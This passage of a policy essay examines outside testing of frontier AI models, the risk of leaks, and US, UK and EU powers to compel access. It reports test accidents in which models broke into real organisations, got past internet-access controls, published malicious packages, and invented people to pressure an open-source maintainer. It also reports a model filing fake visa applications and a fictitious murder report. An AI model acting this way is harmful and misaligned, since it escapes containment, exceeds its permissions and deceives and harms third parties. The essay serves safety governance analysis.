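Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for access, develop shared security standards, and collect data on real incidents to correct the risk ratings.

Charnock and colleagues think grey-box access is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues seem to disagree, because grey-box access includes further training of the model, which they put in their most dangerous category. The risk depends largely on which copy of the model the testers change. If they train a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes it, the altered model never reaches the public. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolating this kind of training. They also treat tampering with the model as a major risk, but their list of controls has no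 entry for it.

The proposals also leave out government testers. Many of the technical controls would work as well for AISI as for METR, but contracts might not. If a foreign institute broke its agreement, the developer's main remedy would probably be to deny it access to the next model. And a government that learns of a danger to its hospitals may be unwilling to wait while the developer decides what the government can tell them.

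### How the risk grows with the number of assessors

Suppose each assessor has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious leak. The chance that at least one of n assessors does so is

1 − 0.99^n.

If each assessor independently had a 1% chance of a security incident, the chance of at least one incident would be about 2% with two assessors and about 9.6% with ten. The 1% is only an illustration. Hurel and colleagues give no measured rate, and they note that companies disclose few incidents.

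The tenth assessor adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the first, but will probably find far fewer new dangers because nine others have already looked. This is a good argument for having few assessors.

It is an equally good argument for better protection. If each of the ten assessors had a 0.1% chance of a leak, the total risk would be about 1%, the same as for one assessor at the original rate. Frequent releases increase the risk. If the 1% applies to each model and ten assessors test three models a year, there are 30 chances for a leak, and the risk of at least one that year is about 26%.

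These figures assume that every assessor handles something worth stealing. A country that receives only a warning can't leak the weights, so it shouldn't count towards the total for that risk. The figures also assume that assessors fail independently. If several share a facility or a contractor, the chance of at least one leak is lower, but a single mistake can affect all of them.

### The accidents of 2026

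In the testing accidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, one contractor's mistake affected three companies. The models did the harm by attacking real systems during tests, and the published accounts describe no theft of weights and no intruder using a model. In May, Hurel and colleagues had concentrated on people who steal or mishandle a model, so they mostly left out the danger of a model causing harm during testing.

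After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The tests used an environment from the contractor Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise, at least at first.

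In one of the three cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model got into a database belonging to the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. When there were signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped. Three cases are too few to show that newer models are safer.

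Irregular's environment caused the same problem for other clients. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular about its own. Meta later confirmed a case too. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* quotes a spokesperson who called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The Record reported that Irregular still did not say how many incidents there had been when it published findings from its investigation.

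In a separate accident at AISI, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models with the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

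In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

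### Whether the accidents count against outsiders

OpenAI's own tests produced an accident at least as serious. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The Medicare breach also happened during OpenAI's internal work. Excluding foreign governments and independent evaluators would not have prevented either incident.

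Having the home government do all the outside assessment would have prevented AISI's accident, but perhaps not those involving the contractor Irregular. Developers use Irregular's environments in their own testing programmes and could continue to do so. CAISI has not reported a similar accident, but it publishes so little that this is only weak evidence that it is more careful.

AISI also found its problem faster than Anthropic did. The agents' actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering what was happening. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company found it only in late July, when another developer's disclosure prompted it to look. Both needed monitoring that could stop a model during a test, and both say they are improving theirs.

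Outside testing adds a danger because, when two organisations share responsibility for a test, each may assume that the other has closed the internet connection, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular. The organisations could avoid this by having one named person check the connection from inside the test environment before every run. Restricting outsiders to black-box access would not help, because a model can attack a stranger's server even if the tester cannot see the model's internals.

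Cutting off the internet would prevent many of these accidents, but it would also make the tests less realistic. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular blamed its failures on "human oversight" but maintained that a full test of cyber capability requires internet access. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. Testers can also simulate the outside world, as AISI did for its supply-chain tests of Astra. Simulation protects people outside the test, though Astra often suspected that its surroundings were not real.

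The accidents also strengthen the case for allowing only a few testers. Even AISI, with its large technical staff, did not monitor a dangerous test live. A new institute with ten people would probably do worse, and it would be safer for it to give its tests to AISI to run. An accident at a rival country's institute could be even more dangerous, because the country it hit might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

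## Who has the legal power and the means to require outside assessment

Outside testers have so far relied almost entirely on developers' consent for access to models. The US government can cut off access to a model, but no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing. Britain has a well-funded testing institute, but it has no legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to demand access and fine companies that refuse, but only for models on its own market.

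### What American law requires

Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI test their models under commitments they can abandon at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI has no power to subpoena documents or delay a launch. A company that discovered a dangerous capability could legally refuse the test and release the model.

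President Trump's order of 2 June, Executive Order 14409, did not change this. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would therefore not be covered. Developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" for early access.

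The 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, not at general release, as Chatham House described it. The order doesn't mention foreign testers. If AISI counted as a trusted partner, it would get the model only after the American review. The order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody outside the government can tell whether AISI would qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the government publish criteria.

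The federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers, so they would be independent of them. They would be much less independent of the Pentagon, which already pays for their work.

The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, which Insurance Journal (2026) described as compulsion in spite of the order. Strictly speaking, the ban is compatible with the order, because the clause limits only what that section authorises and another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws.

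Those powers put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary scheme. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know it has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reports.

### How export controls reach a tester

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers, often in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner in the world. Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments,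 so one department can cut off a foreign tester within hours.

The letter covered sending the model outside the United States, which would include giving a tester in London access. It also covered "deemed exports". Under this rule, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence to use the model, and so did a British employee of an American evaluator.

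The regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign, so an evaluator's team could include them as well as American citizens. But the regulations do treat organisations incorporated abroad as foreign, so AISI probably could not have got around the letter by giving the work to an American member of staff.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling, and the choice matters a great deal to testers:

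| What counts as the export | Foreign tester using an API | Foreign tester who receives the weights | Developer's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Not affected | Needs a licence | Those who handle the weights need one |
| Certain dangerous outputs | Needs a licence for tests that produce them | Needs a licence | Those who would see such outputs need one |
| Any use of the model | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | All need one |

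Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit export law best. Controlling them would not affect most outside testing, but it could stop foreign researchers at the company from fixing the problem that worried the government. Controlling outputs would affect cyber testers most, because a successful test may produce a working attack.

The June letter took the broadest of the three approaches. Harvard Law Review considers that approach too broad, since a user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities, but the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

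No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the Anthropic customer who had sued dropped its case once access was restored. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. If the bill becomes law, foreign testers will have a much weaker argument.

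Export controls could restrict what even an American evaluator reports abroad. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that nothing in the directive stopped an American from using the model and forwarding its answers to a foreigner. However, researchers writing for Just Security have found that a model's outputs are sometimes controlled technology themselves. An evaluator could probably tell AISI that a model had broken into a network, but might need a licence to send the code the model used.

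The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the ban on foreigners was most likely a by-product of using the only legal tool available, not an attempt to cut off Europe. That seems plausible, because the reported worry was a jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used just as well. A law written for unsafe models could require companies to test their models and to fix or withdraw unsafe ones, regardless of anyone's nationality.

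### The demand for incident reports

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that reporting security incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty and not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The Polish radio station RMF24 reported in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that the model had also told the Philadelphia police about a fictitious murder.

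The task force said it would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalty. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force with officials including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. But the task force is not a regulator, and no federal law requires such reports, as Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin note in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Bills that would require them have stalled in Congress.

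Under the statement, as RMF24 describes it, companies are also expected to cooperate with the institutions they have harmed. Neither account makes clear whether that includes foreign institutions. If it does, the demand would have helped Australia more in the Medicare case than any right to test.

### Britain has an institute without powers

AISI can't compel a company to share a model. According to eWeek, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but stressed that AISI was already getting recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Eight weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still couldn't compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this.

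A British law would have to define what a company must hand over. As eWeek points out, testing a model on its own is different from testing an agent with passwords, network access and permission to run programs. If the law covered only the model, assessors might miss the behaviour that caused most of the accidents of 2026.

British legislation would also conflict with American law. If Britain had ordered Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5 on 13 June, the company could have obeyed only by breaking the Commerce Department's directive. A company in that position will probably obey the government that can prosecute its executives. It might then stop selling in Britain to avoid the fines. The legislation would be most useful against a developer that was merely reluctant, and much less useful against one under orders from Washington.

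### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers, which it would exercise through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

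If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards, restrict the model within the EU, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can use these powers only after the model has entered that market.

A company that refuses information or access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* warned in May that there was no guarantee companies would comply.

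The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. The EU cybersecurity agency tested Mythos 5 in September, but it got the model through months of negotiation and is separate from the AI Office, so its test was not an Article 92 evaluation.

### Models that are not on the EU market

The European Commission's powers depend on where a company supplies its model. Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the rules on general-purpose models to any provider, European or not, that places one on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. So the Commission has no general right to test a model before release, although it can ask for the developer's earlier test reports once the model is on the market.

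If Anthropic supplies Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the model is probably outside the Commission's authority, even if someone steals it and uses it to attack a hospital in Lyon. An internal research model like the one that entered the Medicare portal is probably outside its authority too. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it would not apply to the NSA's cyber operations with Mythos.

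The Commission could rely on Article 2, which also covers AI systems outside the EU if their output is used inside it. An American consultancy that used Mythos 5.1 to assess job applicants for a German client might fall under this rule. But the rule applies to companies that provide or use AI systems, whereas Articles 91 and 92 apply to providers of models. It would also be odd to say that the output of an attack on a hospital is "used" there.

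The second argument comes from a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. It says the duties for models don't apply to purely internal uses that leave people's rights unaffected. OpenAI's agents arguably affected people's rights when they took over a German wiki. This argument might help the Commission in a borderline case, but a court is unlikely to let a recital override the condition that the model must be on the market.

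Developers therefore have a reason to keep their most dangerous models out of Europe. They would lose some customers, but the Commission would have no right to examine those models. The Commission could still question a company about the models it sells in Europe and about how it manages risk in general.

The conflict with American export law would arise here too, because Commission officials are foreign nationals. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts, so it might avoid a ban like the one in June by having Americans test the model in the United States. Whether they could then send their findings to Brussels would depend on how Commerce treats outputs.

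### Money, staff and published results

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, while Lee and Hedlin give $15 million. The official amount is unclear because neither source identifies the appropriation behind its figure, and one figure might include money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The difference matters little when comparing CAISI with AISI, because Lee and Hedlin put AISI's budget at nearly $90 million, about six times the higher CAISI figure and nine times the lower one.

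The Next Web says CAISI has fewer than 200 staff. It probably has far fewer, because a budget of $10 million would allow only $50,000 for each of 200 people, which wouldn't cover an experienced engineer's salary, let alone computing power.

American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Lee and Hedlin cite. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most basic audit costs at least $300,000. Auditing all 59 American models would therefore cost at least $17.7 million, more than either figure for CAISI's budget. Most of those models don't need an audit, and CAISI can do narrower tests for less, but it could not afford to examine more than a few models thoroughly each year.

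CAISI has little funding and unstable leadership. The White House dismissed its director, Collin Burns, in April, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, although he had given up valuable stock to take the job. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so excluding those companies' former employees leaves few candidates. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director.

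CAISI's findings may still carry great weight. When a member of Congress asked whether a warning call from Amazon's chief executive had led to the June letter, Kessler would not confirm the call. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation, and that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job. If CAISI did that evaluation, a very small centre helped to shut down two models worldwide. Nobody outside the government can check its work, because CAISI has stopped publishing.

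China has the opposite problem to Britain's. Lee and Hedlin write that its regulators have great power over technology companies but that some lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access. The regulators have sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting releases, but have not set up a single specialised body for AI safety.

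### Why developers let assessors in

Developers submit to voluntary tests partly to avoid compulsory ones. Several draft bills would let CAISI require evaluations and impose conditions on a model's release, and The Next Web describes the voluntary agreements as a way for companies to show that such laws are unnecessary. Developers also benefit directly from the tests, because government testers find flaws before customers or criminals do.

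Some developers now ask for regulation but disagree about its form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body that starts with voluntary reviews. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) also says that governments should require developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results.

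OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and writing the main state AI laws into federal law, which would override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would suit a company that prefers one regulator to fifty. It would also make any weakness in the federal version much harder to correct, because Illinois could no longer require its own audits.

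The accord that six companies signed in September adds a little pressure. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary, and a company that missed the deadline would risk little beyond embarrassment.

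The June episode may have discouraged cooperation, though the threat of export controls should encourage it. Anthropic reportedly let the US government test Fable 5 before release and got its approval, but the government blocked the model three days after launch anyway. A developer will be less willing to accept a 30-day review if passing it offers no protection. The government could fix this by promising not to restrict a model it has cleared unless new evidence appears, and by publishing at least an outline of any such evidence.

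### Accepting another country's tests

Developers also have good reason to resist repeated tests. Eleven countries now have institutes like AISI. If each ran its own test, and each test cost the same as a basic audit, $300,000, assessing a single model would cost $3.3 million. Assessing three models a year would cost $9.9 million, about the lower figure for CAISI's annual budget. The developer would also have to host eleven teams.

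Under mutual recognition, two institutes could run full tests while the other nine read the results. If reading them cost each of the nine $20,000, the total would fall to $780,000 per model, a saving of about three-quarters. Two full tests cost more than one, but they make it less likely that every country will inherit the same mistake, as regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The European Union and the United States already do something similar with medicines. They accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Each first had to confirm that the other's inspectors were competent, and the American regulator did not finish clearing the EU's then 28 member states until July 2019, more than two years after the agreement. AI institutes would need a faster process, since a frontier model may be out of date within months.

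The institutes would also need to agree on which version of a model they are testing and how many attempts it gets. The testers would have to share their methods and records as well as the score, so that the other institutes could judge the work. An institute that doubted a result should be able to repeat the test. CAISI could not take part on these terms while it keeps its results private, and nobody abroad can recognise a benchmark they can't see because it is classified.

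The AI Act already lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition software, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models. The Commission could still treat a good AISI test as a reason not to run its own evaluation. Anthropic would then have a commercial reason to let AISI test its models, and Britain could benefit from the EU's legal power without passing a law of its own.

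Sam Altman has proposed a much less mutual arrangement, according to Axios, in which an American-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, with access to frontier models as the reward for complying. A country that did not comply would lose access, but it is hard to see who could impose the same penalty on the United States. Mutual recognition would instead require the US government to accept some foreign tests as good enough and to promise not to cut off a partner's testers partway through a test.
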